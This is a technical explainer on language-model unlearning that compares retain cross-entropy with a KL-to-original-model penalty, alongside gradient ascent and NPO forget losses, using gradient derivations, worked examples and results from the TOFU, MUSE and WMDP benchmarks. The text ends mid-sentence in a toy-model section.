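# Gradient descent on retained data versus KL divergence to the original model as regularizers in language-model unlearning

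## Unlearning by lowering likelihood, and why it needs a retain term

Machine unlearning is the task of changing a trained model so that it behaves as if part of its training data had never been there. For a language model, that part might be a private person's biography, a copyrighted novel, or technical writing that would help someone build a weapon. Deleting the text and retraining from scratch would achieve this, but a full training run costs far too much to repeat for every removal request. Developers can instead train the finished model a little further to make the unwanted text less probable, but this tends to damage the model's other abilities. The usual remedy is to add a second loss on text the model should keep, and two versions are widely used. Retain cross-entropy is ordinary next-word training on that text. The KL-to-original penalty uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure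 of how much two probability distributions differ, to penalize departures from the predictions the model made on that text before unlearning.

The *forget set* is the text to remove, and the *retain set* is the text used to protect everything else the model has learned. The *original model* is the model before unlearning, when it has been trained on the forget set. A *retrained model* has gone through the same training without the forget set. When training one is feasible, it is the reference for perfect unlearning.

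### Gradient ascent

A language model reads a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probability of a whole answer y after a prompt x is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm, the log-likelihood, is a sum:

log p(y|x) = log p(y₁|x) + log p(y₂|x, y₁) + …

Ordinary training minimises the negative log-likelihood, also called cross-entropy or prediction loss. A token to which the model gives probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. The loss is 4.6 at probability 0.01 and 13.8 at one in a million, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

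Gradient ascent (GA) takes the same loss on the forget set and climbs it. Written as something to minimise, with its gradient:

GA loss = average over the forget set of log p(y|x)

GA gradient = average over the forget set of ∇ log p(y|x)

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Negative Preference Optimization* why gradient ascent on the forget set should work as unlearning. The original model was trained by gradient descent on the forget and retain sets together, so ascending the loss on the forget set should roughly undo that set's effect on the model.

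The problem with gradient ascent is that it pushes hardest on text to which the model already assigns low probability. A language model computes a raw score (a *logit*) for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability p, the derivative of log p with respect to that token's score is 1 − p. In ordinary training, the upward push on the score therefore shrinks as p rises, and is down to 0.1 when p reaches 0.9. Gradient ascent reverses the sign, so the downward push grows from 0.1 to 0.999 as p falls from 0.9 to 0.001, and it stays close to 1 as p falls further.

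GA's unbounded loss contributes to the damage, as most accounts say, but its gradient matters more. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) notes that the loss has no upper limit, and that the model can keep raising it either by lowering the target token's score or by raising other tokens' scores until the target's probability approaches zero. The second way helps explain why an over-trained GA model produces junk. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) works out that GA's forget gradient is bounded by √2 times the sensitivity of the scores to the weights, but it doesn't vanish. An unbounded loss would do little harm if the gradient faded as the loss grew.

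Zhang and colleagues call the result *catastrophic collapse*. When they used GA alone to forget 5% of the invented authors in TOFU, a question-answering benchmark, the model's general ability quickly dropped to zero. Its resemblance to a retrained model improved very briefly before dropping too, and its outputs became gibberish. With 1% to forget, GA forgot best at the sixth gradient step and then got drastically worse. Zhang and colleagues found no discernible pattern in when to stop. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) reports a similar collapse in Qwen-7B. After 100 steps of GA, the model still reproduced the planted strings about 87% of the time. At 400 steps and beyond, it scored zero on all 360 probes. By then the model couldn't do anything else either, so the zeros don't show what it had forgotten.

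### Negative preference optimization

The fix that Zhang and colleagues propose comes from preference training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) shows a model a better and a worse response to the same prompt, and raises the first relative to the second, with a frozen copy of the model as the reference. Treat each forget example as a worse response that has no better partner, drop the missing term, and what remains is negative preference optimization (NPO). Let r be the current probability of the forget text divided by its probability under the original model. Then:

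NPO loss = (2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + r^β)

NPO gradient = average over the forget set of W · ∇ log p(y|x), where W = 2r^β / (r^β + 1)

NPO's gradient is GA's with each example weighted by W. Unlearning starts from the original model, where r = 1 and W = 1, so the first step of NPO is exactly a step of GA. As the text becomes less probable than it was under the original model, r and W both fall towards zero. The loss cannot go below zero, and it approaches zero only as r does.

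The constant β sets how quickly the weight fades. If a forget text has become a hundred times less probable (r = 0.01), its weight is 0.02 with β = 1 and 0.77 with β = 0.1, a common setting. As β goes to zero, NPO becomes GA.

The weight can still become small at a low β, because r covers a whole answer. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* points out that NPO, as published, sums the log-ratios over all the tokens before applying the weight. If each token in a fifty-token answer has become half as probable, r is about 10⁻¹⁵, and even at β = 0.1 the weight is down to 0.06. The length of the forget text therefore affects the weight, and it also matters in practice. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) split TOFU's forget answers by length and found that NPO came closer to the retrained model on the longer half (a forget-quality score of 0.81, where 1 is best) than on the shorter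 half (0.58). They also found that the weights mostly stay near 1 during the first epoch, so NPO behaves much like GA early on and can lose considerable general ability before the weights fall.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in two-class logistic regression, drift grows linearly with the number of steps under GA and logarithmically under NPO. The model has a weight vector θ and predicts a label from the inner product of θ with the input. The theorem assumes n forget examples in at least n dimensions, with inputs close to orthogonal (no inner product between two of them exceeds a constant over n), and plain gradient descent for t steps of size η on the forget loss alone. Drift is the Euclidean distance between the model's raw scores on the forget examples before and after those steps. Under GA it lies between two constant multiples of ηt/√n. Under NPO it lies between two expressions of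 the form √n · log(1 + C·ηt/n), up to a constant factor that depends on β.

A sketch for one example shows where the logarithm comes from. Let s be how far the example's log-probability has fallen, so that r = e^(−s). Under GA the push is roughly a constant c once the example is mostly forgotten, and s grows like ct. Under NPO the push carries the weight W, which lies between r^β and 2r^β, so s grows at a rate of about c·e^(−βs). The solution is

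s = (1/β) · log(1 + βct)

With c = 1, GA lowers the log-probability by 10,000 over 10,000 steps, while NPO lowers it by 9 at β = 1 and by 69 at β = 0.1. In the first ten steps, though, the two methods are close at β = 0.1, with GA lowering it by 10 and NPO by 7. This fits what Fan and colleagues saw in the first epoch.

The theorem covers a linear model with no retain set, and it measures drift only on the forget examples. It also assumes near-orthogonal inputs, which is about the most favourable case, since forgetting one example then barely affects another. Natural-language sentences are far from orthogonal, but the rates do seem to carry over. Fan and colleagues measured how far Llama-2-7B moved from its original predictions during unlearning on TOFU, and found that this drift grew roughly logarithmically under NPO but rose sharply under GA.

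*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes NPO's comparison with the original model as an anchor that limits the size of the updates. But the original model enters the NPO loss only through its probabilities on the *forget* text, so the loss slows the model's departure from the original without directly constraining its behavior on other text. The model can still lose its general usefulness. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran NPO with no second loss on news articles and on the Harry Potter books, and their measure of general usefulness was 0.0 on both, the same as for GA. They compared the model with a retrained one after each epoch and stopped at the first epoch where its usefulness had fallen below the retrained model's. On the news articles, the original model started at 55.2 and the threshold was 55.0, so the whole fall to zero must have happened within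 a single epoch.

Newer forget losses go further and switch off entirely at a set point. *BLADE* (2026) raises the entropy of the model's next-token predictions (how evenly the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary) up to a preset fraction of the maximum, beyond which the gradient is exactly zero. This limits how far the loss pushes the prediction at each forget token, but it doesn't penalize damage to the model's predictions on other text.

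### Adding a retain term

Many changes to a model's weights would make a given paragraph less probable. Some remove a fact, while others damage the model's grammar. A forget loss measures only how much a change lowers the probability of the forget text, so it cannot distinguish between the two kinds of change. Training therefore also needs a retain term, computed on text the model should still handle well.

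There is evidence that unlearning does more damage to knowledge that is similar to what is being forgotten. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) unlearned 5% of their invented authors from Llama-2-7B and tracked its answers to other questions during training. Even with a retain loss, accuracy fell sharply on the other invented authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on general facts about the world. They call this knowledge entanglement, and it suggests that text similar to what the model is meant to forget needs the most protection.

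Nearly every method in this family therefore minimises a sum of two terms, which Fan and colleagues write in this general form:

average forget loss over the forget set + λ × average retain loss over the retain set

The number λ is the *retain weight*, and setting it to 0 leaves only the forget loss. The forget loss can be GA, NPO or another, and the retain loss is usually either cross-entropy on the retain set or the KL-to-original penalty. GA with retain cross-entropy is called *gradient difference*. Papers write the other combinations as GA+KL, NPO+RT and so on, where RT is the NPO paper's label for retain cross-entropy. In their comparisons on TOFU, Maini and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both gave GA and its retain loss equal weight, λ = 1.

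The size of λ matters only relative to the forget loss. Most of these experiments use AdamW, which rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradients, so doubling both terms changes almost nothing, as Zhang and colleagues remark. λ controls the direction of each step, meaning how much of it goes to forgetting and how much to repair. That balance also depends on the sizes of the two gradients, which change during training, so a fixed λ doesn't keep the balance constant.

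A retain term also doesn't guarantee that the model settles anywhere in particular. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) analyses training that alternates ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set, starting from a minimum that the original model had reached. It derives a condition under which random variation between batches pushes the model out of that minimum, and shows that the condition is essentially tight. The model must leave the minimum to forget anything. How easily it leaves depends on the coupling between the forget and retain sets, which depends on the data and the model as well as on λ.

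### Three test beds

Most of the evidence on retain terms comes from three benchmarks. They differ in what the model should forget and, despite their shared vocabulary, in what counts as forgetting.

**TOFU** represents the privacy concern. Maini and colleagues have in mind a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article and asks for removal under a right-to-be-forgotten law. To imitate this case, they had GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors, then trained models on all 4,000 pairs. Since the authors are fictitious, the models could have learned about them only from this training, and producing a retrained model takes little compute because it requires training only on the remaining authors. The tasks are to forget 2, 10 or 20 authors, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data.

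The benchmark measures forgetting with a *truth ratio*. For each forget question, this is the average probability of five wrong answers written in the same style, divided by the probability of a paraphrase of the right answer, with a correction for length. The ratio is low when a model retains what it learned about the author. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the distributions of these ratios for the unlearned and retrained models, and its p-value is the *forget quality*. A high value means the test found no significant difference between the distributions, and researchers usually treat values above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

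This is a strange use of a p-value, because failing to find a difference is weaker than showing there is none. The 0.05 threshold is also easier to pass on the 1% task, which has 40 forget questions, than on the 10% task, which has 400, because a test on 40 questions has much less power to detect a difference.

The other score, *model utility*, is the harmonic mean of nine numbers. These are the probability of the right answer, its ROUGE overlap with the model's own answer, and a truth-ratio score, each measured on the retained authors, on real authors and on world facts. The harmonic mean is near zero if any one of the nine is. In Fan and colleagues' runs on the 5% task, GA alone kept a truth-ratio score of 0.40 on real authors, but its utility was 0.00 because ROUGE had fallen to 0.00 on all three sets of questions. The original model's utility was 0.62. GA's forget quality in the same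 runs was about two in a billion, so the collapsed model did not resemble the retrained one either.

**MUSE** is closest to the copyright concern, although it covers privacy too. Lee and colleagues use two bodies of real text, BBC news articles from after August 2023 and the Harry Potter books, and pick base models that had not seen either. They score four things that matter here (the full benchmark adds the size of the forget set and repeated removal requests):

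- *Verbatim memory*: give the model the opening of a forget passage and measure how closely its continuation matches the real one.
- *Knowledge memory*: ask questions about the forget text and measure how closely the answers match.
- *Privacy leakage*: run a membership inference attack, which tries to tell from the model's loss whether a passage was in its training data, and compare the attack's success with its success against the retrained model. Zero is ideal. A large negative number means the forget text still looks familiar (under-unlearning). A large positive one means its loss is abnormally high (over-unlearning), which also gives the removal away.
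- *Utility*: the knowledge-memory score again, this time on the retain set.

The scores of the reference models, and of GA and NPO with no retain term, show how these fit together.

| Corpus and model | Verbatim memory | Knowledge memory | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| News, retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| News, GA alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
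| News, NPO alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| Books, original | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Books, retrained | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0.0 | 74.5 |
| Books, GA alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | −25.0 | 0.0 |
| Books, NPO alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | −24.3 | 0.0 |

A retrained model can guess well enough to score about a third on the memory test for news it has never read, so a score of zero is further from the target than it looks. Privacy leakage is also not a sufficient measure on its own. On news, GA reaches 5.2, just outside the ±5 range that Lee and colleagues count as a pass, but the resulting model is useless.

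*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests for knowledge that could be misused, using 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions to cover material closely related to dangerous knowledge, without the most sensitive parts. Random guessing gives 25% accuracy, so the aim is to lower the model's accuracy on WMDP to about 25% without changing its accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of academic multiple-choice questions. Zephyr-7B, the model in most of these experiments, starts at about two-thirds on the biosecurity questions and a little over 40% on the cybersecurity ones. Li and colleagues unlearn only those two subjects because they doubted that the benefit of unlearning chemistry would outweigh the loss of general ability.

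The forget set here consists of documents related to the test questions, such as biology papers, rather than the questions themselves. The developer trains on these documents and hopes that the model loses knowledge of the whole domain, including answers to questions it was never shown. In TOFU, by contrast, the forget questions are the training data. To check the public questions, Li and colleagues held back 122 biosecurity items that they judged too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on those as on the public set, both before and after unlearning.

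MMLU is a coarse measure of what a model retains, because an average over many subjects can hide a large loss in one. Li and colleagues' own method, which alters the model's internal activations rather than directly changing its output probabilities, left Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score almost intact, but accuracy fell sharply on virology and computer security, the two subjects closest to the forget sets. WMDP also has no retrained model to compare against. Its target is chance accuracy, so it can detect a model that still answers hazardous questions but not one that has been over-unlearned. A model that scores below 25% because it systematically avoids the right answers has not forgotten them, yet it ranks above a model at chance because lower accuracy is treated as better.

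## What the two retain penalties measure

Both retain penalties score one next-token prediction at a time. Take a position in a retain text, with everything before it as context, and let y be the token that actually comes next. Write p(v) for the probability the current model gives to a token v at that position, and q(v) for the probability the original model gave it. The losses at that position are:

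retain cross-entropy = −log p(y)

KL-to-original penalty = sum over all tokens v of q(v) · log(q(v) / p(v))

At each position in the retain text, cross-entropy depends only on the probability the model assigns to the actual next token, y. The KL penalty depends on the probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary (32,000 for Llama-2). It uses the retain text only for contexts, and its targets are the original model's predictions. Cross-entropy reaches zero only if the model becomes certain of y, whereas KL is zero whenever the current prediction matches the original one, even if both are uncertain.

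Papers differ in how they combine the loss across tokens. Maini and colleagues average the cross-entropy over the tokens of each answer, not the question. Their KL formula averages over the whole sequence from its second token, so as written it covers the question too. Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, sum the KL over the sequence, which gives a 200-token passage ten times the weight of a 20-token one. The same retain weight, such as λ = 1, can therefore produce penalties of different strength in two papers that both report "KL".

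Papers also use different names for the two penalties. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) calls them GD and KL, and pairs each with four forget losses to get eight standard baselines. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) calls them GDR and KLR.

### Where they came from

Both penalties come from continual learning, where a network learns a series of tasks and tends to forget the earlier ones. A common remedy is rehearsal, which means keeping a few examples from each old task and continuing to train on them. *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and Stone, 2022) lists three losses as interchangeable options for these examples: cross-entropy on the stored labels, KL divergence between the network's current outputs and its saved ones, and the squared difference between current and saved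 raw scores. The first two are the retain penalties used in language-model unlearning.

Maini and colleagues credit gradient difference to Liu and colleagues, which is a loose attribution. Liu and colleagues work with image classifiers, and their method uses no gradient ascent. It trains a separate copy of the network for any task the user may later want removed, and unlearns by deleting the copy. They argue against making a model as wrong as possible on the removed data, because abnormal errors reveal that the model once learned it. Their baselines come closest to gradient difference. They rehearse the old tasks while training the network towards uniform guesses on the forgotten one. On three of their four image benchmarks, these baselines' outputs on the forgotten task always differed more from a retrained network's than retrained networks' outputs differed from one another.

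*Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) introduced the KL penalty to language-model unlearning. Its loss is a weighted sum of three terms: gradient ascent on undesirable answers, cross-entropy towards random unrelated answers to the same prompts, and KL to the original model on normal text. Yao, Xu and Liu first tried cross-entropy on the normal text, but found that it didn't preserve normal performance well and that matching the original model's outputs worked best. They tested this on one small model, OPT-1.3B, and one task, removing harmful answers.

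Maini and colleagues then used both penalties as TOFU baselines in 2024, and most later papers take their definitions from there. The two can also be combined. SCRUB, as described in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024), minimises both ordinary cross-entropy and the KL divergence to the original model on the retain set, and maximises the same KL on the forget set.

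### The push on each score

The formulas look more different than they are. To compare them, look at the gradient each one sends to the model's raw scores. If z(v) is the score of token v, then

log p(y) = z(y) − log(sum over all tokens u of exp z(u))

The derivative of the last term with respect to z(v) is p(v). So the gradient of −log p(y) is p(v) for every token except y, and p(y) − 1 for y itself. With a *one-hot* distribution, which puts probability 1 on y and 0 on everything else, this becomes

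cross-entropy gradient = p − one-hot(y)

For the KL penalty, split the logarithm. The part with log q doesn't involve the current model, so its gradient is zero. What remains is the sum of q(v) · (−log p(v)), which is an average of cross-entropies, one for each token the original model considered possible, weighted by how probable it was. Averaging their gradients gives

KL gradient = p − q

The cross-entropy penalty pulls the current prediction towards the token in the text, and the KL penalty pulls it towards the original model's whole distribution.

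By the same split, the two penalties differ only in where their labels come from. Replacing the true next token with a random draw from q makes the expected cross-entropy equal to the KL penalty plus the entropy of q, which is constant during unlearning. Cross-entropy on text sampled from the original model is therefore KL to the original model, up to a constant and sampling noise.

In an example with a three-token vocabulary, the original model predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the text continues with the second token. The forget loss then shifts the prediction to (0.5, 0.2, 0.3).

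| Current prediction | Cross-entropy | Its gradient | KL penalty | Its gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), no drift | 1.61 | (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), after drift | 1.61 | (0.5, −0.8, 0.3) | 0.13 | (−0.2, 0, 0.2) |

Training moves against the gradient, so a negative entry raises a token's score. Before any drift, the KL penalty does nothing, while cross-entropy already pushes hard towards the second token. After the drift, the KL penalty raises the first token and lowers the third, which undoes the damage. Cross-entropy has the same value as before, because the second token still has probability 0.2, even though a fifth of the probability has moved from the first token to the third.

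Starting from (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), a step of size 1 on the scores under the KL penalty gives a prediction of about (0.58, 0.19, 0.23), which is closer to the original. The same step under cross-entropy gives about (0.31, 0.46, 0.23). Both lower the third token's probability by about 0.07, but cross-entropy moves the first token, which was the most likely under the original model, further from its original probability.

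Cross-entropy on retained data rewards fit to the text, which often limits drift from the original model but can also cause it. It is therefore a little misleading to describe both penalties as ways to limit drift, as *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) does when it introduces the retain term. The paper's own method uses KL.

### When the two nearly coincide

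Subtract the KL gradient from the cross-entropy gradient and the current prediction cancels:

difference = q − one-hot(y)

In the example, the gap is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) in both rows. It depends only on how badly the original model predicted that token, not on how far unlearning has gone. The absolute values of its entries add up to 2 · (1 − q(y)), which is 1.6 here. If the original model had given the true token a probability of 0.98, the total would be 0.04, and the two penalties would be practically the same.

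TOFU is close to that second case. Its original model has trained for five epochs on the question-and-answer pairs that later serve as the retain set. Maini and colleagues report that this training raises the ROUGE score of Llama-2-7B's answers, measured against the true ones, from 0.36 to 0.98. ROUGE depends only on the model's top choices and not on its probabilities, so a high score doesn't prove that q(y) is near 1 everywhere, but q(y) has to be high at most positions in text the model can recite.

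Some retain sets consist of general text instead. In *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024) unlearned Harry Potter passages from Mistral-7B, using 400 paragraphs of ordinary web text as the retain set. Before unlearning, their model had a perplexity of 9.81 on held-out Wikipedia text, so it typically gave the true next token a probability of about 0.10. On text like that, the gap is near its maximum at most positions, and cross-entropy mainly trains the model to predict the particular words of the retain set.

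However, human text is also a sample, drawn from the distribution people write with, so the one-hot targets average out to that distribution over enough text. If the original model predicts that distribution well, the average cross-entropy gradient is close to p − q. In the example, if the next token is the first one 70% of the time, the second 20% and the third 10%, the extra pushes cancel out and the average gradient before any drift is exactly zero.

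The cancellation needs a steady supply of fresh text, though. Ji and colleagues trained for five epochs on their 400 paragraphs, and a model that sees the same few passages repeatedly can learn them. Even with plenty of text, the average pulls the model towards human writing in that genre, and the original model may be tuned for something else, such as answering questions.

A baseline from Yao and colleagues incidentally tests this. They fine-tuned models on BookCorpus, a collection of books, using cross-entropy and no forget loss, then asked the models ordinary factual questions. A separate reward model scored the answers, with higher scores being better.

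| Model | Reward before | Reward after | Similarity to original before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | −3.60 | −5.26 | −0.78 | −1.14 |
| OPT-2.7B | −3.61 | −5.41 | −0.83 | −1.47 |
| Llama-2-7B | −3.34 | −2.94 | −0.42 | −0.44 |

The similarity score compares sampled answers, so even the original model doesn't match itself perfectly. The two OPT models moved well away from their original behaviour and got worse, even though BookCorpus was part of their original training data. Llama-2 hardly moved. A KL penalty on the same books would have left all three models unchanged, because its gradient is zero at the start and there was no other loss term. The test is harsh on cross-entropy, since novels are a poor way to protect question answering, but it shows that the retain loss itself can do damage.

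Using both penalties at once, as SCRUB does, trains the model toward a target between q and the one-hot distribution. With equal weights, the gradients sum to twice the difference between p and the midpoint of those two distributions, which is (0.35, 0.6, 0.05) in the example.

### Which way round the divergence goes

KL divergence isn't symmetric, and researchers write the penalty in both directions. The formula above puts the original model first, KL(original ‖ current), which is usually called *forward* KL. Yao and colleagues, Maini and colleagues, and Wu and Zhou all use this form, and Wu and Zhou call it the standard choice. Liu and colleagues used the *reverse*, KL(current ‖ original), in 2022, and Zhang and colleagues (in the NPO paper) and Ji and colleagues also use it. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use the reverse in *CALIBURN* and cite TOFU for it, although TOFU uses the forward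 form.

Forward KL weights each log-ratio by the original model's probability, so it is large when the current model gives very little probability to tokens that were likely under the original. Yao and colleagues say they chose forward KL because the unlearned model has to cover everything the original covered. Reverse KL weights by the current model's probability, so it is large when the current model has started to produce tokens that were very unlikely under the original.

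| Change in the prediction | KL(original ‖ current) | KL(current ‖ original) |
|---|---|---|
| The drift in the example above | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| A junk token rises from one in a million to 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.06 |
| A sensible token falls from 0.1 to one in a million | 1.06 | 0.11 |

The choice between forward and reverse KL hardly matters for mild drift. But reverse KL is ten times as large as forward KL when the model has begun to insert junk, and the ratio is reversed when it has lost a legitimate alternative. Since gradient ascent tends to end in gibberish, reverse KL might seem better for detecting the damage.

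Its gradient is the problem. For reverse KL, the gradient on the score of token v is

p(v) · (log(p(v) / q(v)) − KL(current ‖ original))

When the junk token's probability reaches 0.5, the reverse penalty pushes its score down with a gradient of about 3.5, against 0.5 for the forward penalty. At 0.999, the reverse gradient has dropped to 0.02, while the forward gradient is about 1. The reverse penalty is stronger early in a collapse but almost absent once the collapse is complete, because every term in its gradient is multiplied by p(v). By then p is close to zero for every token except the junk token, where the bracket approaches zero instead. The forward gradient, p − q, never exceeds 1 for any token, and it fades only when the prediction returns to the original. A retain term has to counteract a forget loss that may already have gone too far, so the forward penalty seems the safer default.

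Wu and Zhou also argue for the forward form because it directly bounds how far the model's output distribution drifts, but the reverse form does too. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability that has moved between tokens is at most the square root of half the KL in either direction. In the example, the forward bound is 0.25 and the probability actually moved is 0.2.

The KL formula printed in a paper is weak evidence of which direction the experiments computed. Most of this work uses PyTorch, whose `kl_div` function takes the current model's log-probabilities first and the target second, but returns KL(target ‖ current). Someone who copies the order of the arguments into a paper will print the reverse of what the code does. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* writes the penalty with a comma, as KL(current, original), which could mean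 either direction. Ji and colleagues say that their baselines follow the code released with both TOFU and NPO, but the formulas in those two papers have opposite directions. The function call in the code is therefore a better guide for reproducing a "KL" result.

### The original model as a target

The KL penalty pulls the model towards the original, which has learned from the forget set, although the goal in the privacy setting is to match a model retrained without that set. Zhang and colleagues state that goal but still define their penalty with the original model. Whether this matters depends on how much the original and retrained models differ on retain text.

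The original and retrained models are often very similar on retained data. In Ji and colleagues' TOFU runs, both have a utility of 0.62 for all three sizes of forget set, and their ROUGE scores on the retained authors differ by at most 0.3 points out of 100. Aggregate scores can agree while the underlying distributions differ, but nothing in these scores suggests that the original model is a bad target for the KL penalty. On MUSE's Harry Potter task, however, the original model does worse than the retrained one on retained knowledge, so a KL penalty that worked perfectly would hold the unlearned model 7.6 points below the retrained model it should resemble.

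A toy experiment by Zhang and colleagues illustrates when the original model's predictions are a poor target for the KL penalty. They trained a small classifier on 200 forget points and 1,000 retain points, with a different rule linking inputs to labels in each group, and measured its KL divergence from a retrained classifier. When the two groups of inputs were centred in different places, the divergence was 1.70 on forget inputs but only 0.02 on retain inputs. In that case, a penalty that keeps the classifier close to its original predictions on retain inputs is almost as good as one that uses the retrained model's predictions. When both groups of inputs came from the same distribution, the divergence was by construction the same on both. They didn't run a KL-to-original penalty in this experiment, but it is fairly clear that with that much overlap, the penalty would preserve predictions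 that unlearning has to change.

The second case arises in language models whenever retain text touches the forgotten subject. In the three-token example, the first token might be a character's name, which the original model gives probability 0.7 only because it was trained on the forgotten novel. A retrained model might predict (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). Once the forget loss has lowered the name to 0.5, the KL penalty obstructs unlearning at this position by pushing the probability back up towards 0.7, while cross-entropy helps by pushing it down, since the text doesn't continue with that name.

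Cross-entropy is arguably the better target in one other respect. The retrained model minimises the same loss on the retain set, so in principle the two share an objective. In practice, unlearning takes a few hundred steps from the original model and may not reach the same weights as retraining. The argument also assumes that the retain text was part of the original training data, but Yao and colleagues allow any normal text, whether a person or another model wrote it. Cross-entropy on text that neither the original nor the retrained model has seen moves the model away from both, whereas KL can use such text without teaching it to the model.

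For some goals, the original model is the right reference. Yao and colleagues want to stop harmful outputs while keeping outputs on normal prompts as close as possible to the original model's, and they explicitly do not aim to imitate a retrained model. They assume that unlearning shouldn't change the normal outputs at all, and the KL penalty directly expresses that requirement. The same is true of removing hazardous knowledge, where the developer wants everything else to stay the same.

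When removal requests are repeated, the "original" model could mean either the first model or the latest unlearned one. The first model still contains everything that later requests removed, and a KL penalty that uses it as the reference can restore some of that knowledge through related retain text. If the developer uses the latest unlearned model instead, the penalty doesn't count damage from earlier rounds, and small losses can build up.

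Each penalty constrains the model only at the positions it covers. Ji and colleagues show this with a model that was unlearning Isaac Newton under gradient ascent and a KL penalty, with Aristotle in the retain set. At epoch 5, the model still gave Aristotle's birthplace correctly, but it could no longer say when or where Geoffrey Hinton was born, which it had answered correctly before and which the retain set didn't cover. By epoch 10, even the answer about Aristotle had broken down into the word "Christmas" repeated over and over. The KL penalty preserves the original predictions only on retain text, and how well it does so depends on its weight relative to the forget loss.

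### What each one costs

The cross-entropy penalty needs only the retain text. A forward pass over the retain batch produces the model's predictions, the loss compares them with the actual next tokens, and a backward pass computes the gradient. The KL penalty also needs the original model's full next-token distribution at every position.

There are two ways to get those distributions. One is to keep a frozen copy of the original model in memory and run it on each retain batch. For a model with seven billion weights at 16-bit precision, the copy takes about 14 GB. The extra time is modest because the frozen copy needs no backward pass. If a backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, a step of gradient ascent with retain cross-entropy takes about as long as six forward passes, three for the forget batch and three for the retain batch. Using KL instead adds a seventh.

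The other way is to run the original model once over the retain set and save its outputs. This avoids the second copy but takes disk space, since each position needs 32,000 numbers, or 64 KB at 16-bit precision. Saving the outputs for 400 question-and-answer pairs of about 100 tokens each takes around 2.6 GB. A million tokens of general text takes 64 GB, and at that size keeping the frozen copy may be more practical.

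NPO already needs the original model, and Yang and colleagues list the cached reference among its drawbacks. But NPO uses only one number from that model per forget example, the log-probability of the whole answer, so a developer can compute these numbers in advance and store them in a few kilobytes. Adding a KL penalty requires extra memory for the full frozen model, unless a copy is already loaded.

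Maini and colleagues limit the computation either penalty requires by sampling one retain example for each forget example, so the work grows with the size of the forget set rather than with all the data the model should retain. When they compare their baselines, they count the extra forward passes, along with the amount of data, as part of a method's budget. By that measure, KL has to outperform cross-entropy to be worth using, but only slightly, because a sixth more computation on a short fine-tuning run is small compared with retraining.

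## How each penalty holds back the forget loss during training

The KL-to-original penalty has no effect on the first step of unlearning, whatever the retain weight, because its gradient is zero until the model changes. NPO's first step is also the same as GA's, so with the same batch and learning rate, GA, NPO, GA+KL and NPO+KL all begin with the same update.

AdamW can make that step large because its rescaling then moves every weight by about the full learning rate, however small the weight's gradient is. A warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually from near zero, makes the step smaller.

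### What happens as the model drifts

Let δ(v) be the change in the raw score of token v since unlearning began, and let avg δ be its average under the original model's probabilities q. Then:

KL penalty = log(sum over all tokens v of q(v) · exp δ(v)) − avg δ

rise in cross-entropy = KL penalty + (avg δ − δ(y))

Both lines are exact, but for small changes the first is about half the variance of δ under q. Variance scales with the square of δ, so halving a small drift cuts the penalty to about a quarter. In the three-token example from the previous section, the KL penalty after the drift was 0.126. It would be 0.027 if the score changes were half as large and 0.006 if they were a quarter as large.

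The second line shows that cross-entropy contains the whole KL penalty plus a term that is linear in the score changes. For small drifts the linear term is larger, and it can have either sign. If forgetting lowers the score of the word that comes next in a retain text, relative to the average, cross-entropy opposes forgetting from the first step. If forgetting raises that score relative to the average, cross-entropy helps forgetting. In the three-token example the linear term is −0.126, which exactly cancels the KL penalty, so the cross-entropy was 1.61 both before and after the drift.

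Whether reducing the retain loss helps or hinders forgetting overall is predictable in one case, when the original model reached a minimum of the loss on the forget and retain sets together. The two sets' gradients then cancel, so they point in opposite directions. GA reverses the forget gradient, which makes it point the same way as the retain gradient, so reducing the retain loss also helps the model forget. On TOFU's 5% task the average retain gradient would be only a nineteenth as long as the forget gradient, so the help would be slight. Real training stops short of the minimum, and even this slight help seems to be absent. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GRU*, tracked the angle between the two gradients on that task and found that they conflicted throughout unlearning.

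### A toy model of where training settles

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism and are not fitted to any experiment. Let s be the drift, measured as how far the log-likelihood of the forget text has fallen. Suppose a drift of s costs λ · 0.25 · s² in KL penalty. Under GA, each unit of drift lowers the forget loss by 1, so the total loss is −s + λ · 0.25 · s². Its minimum is where the two slopes match:

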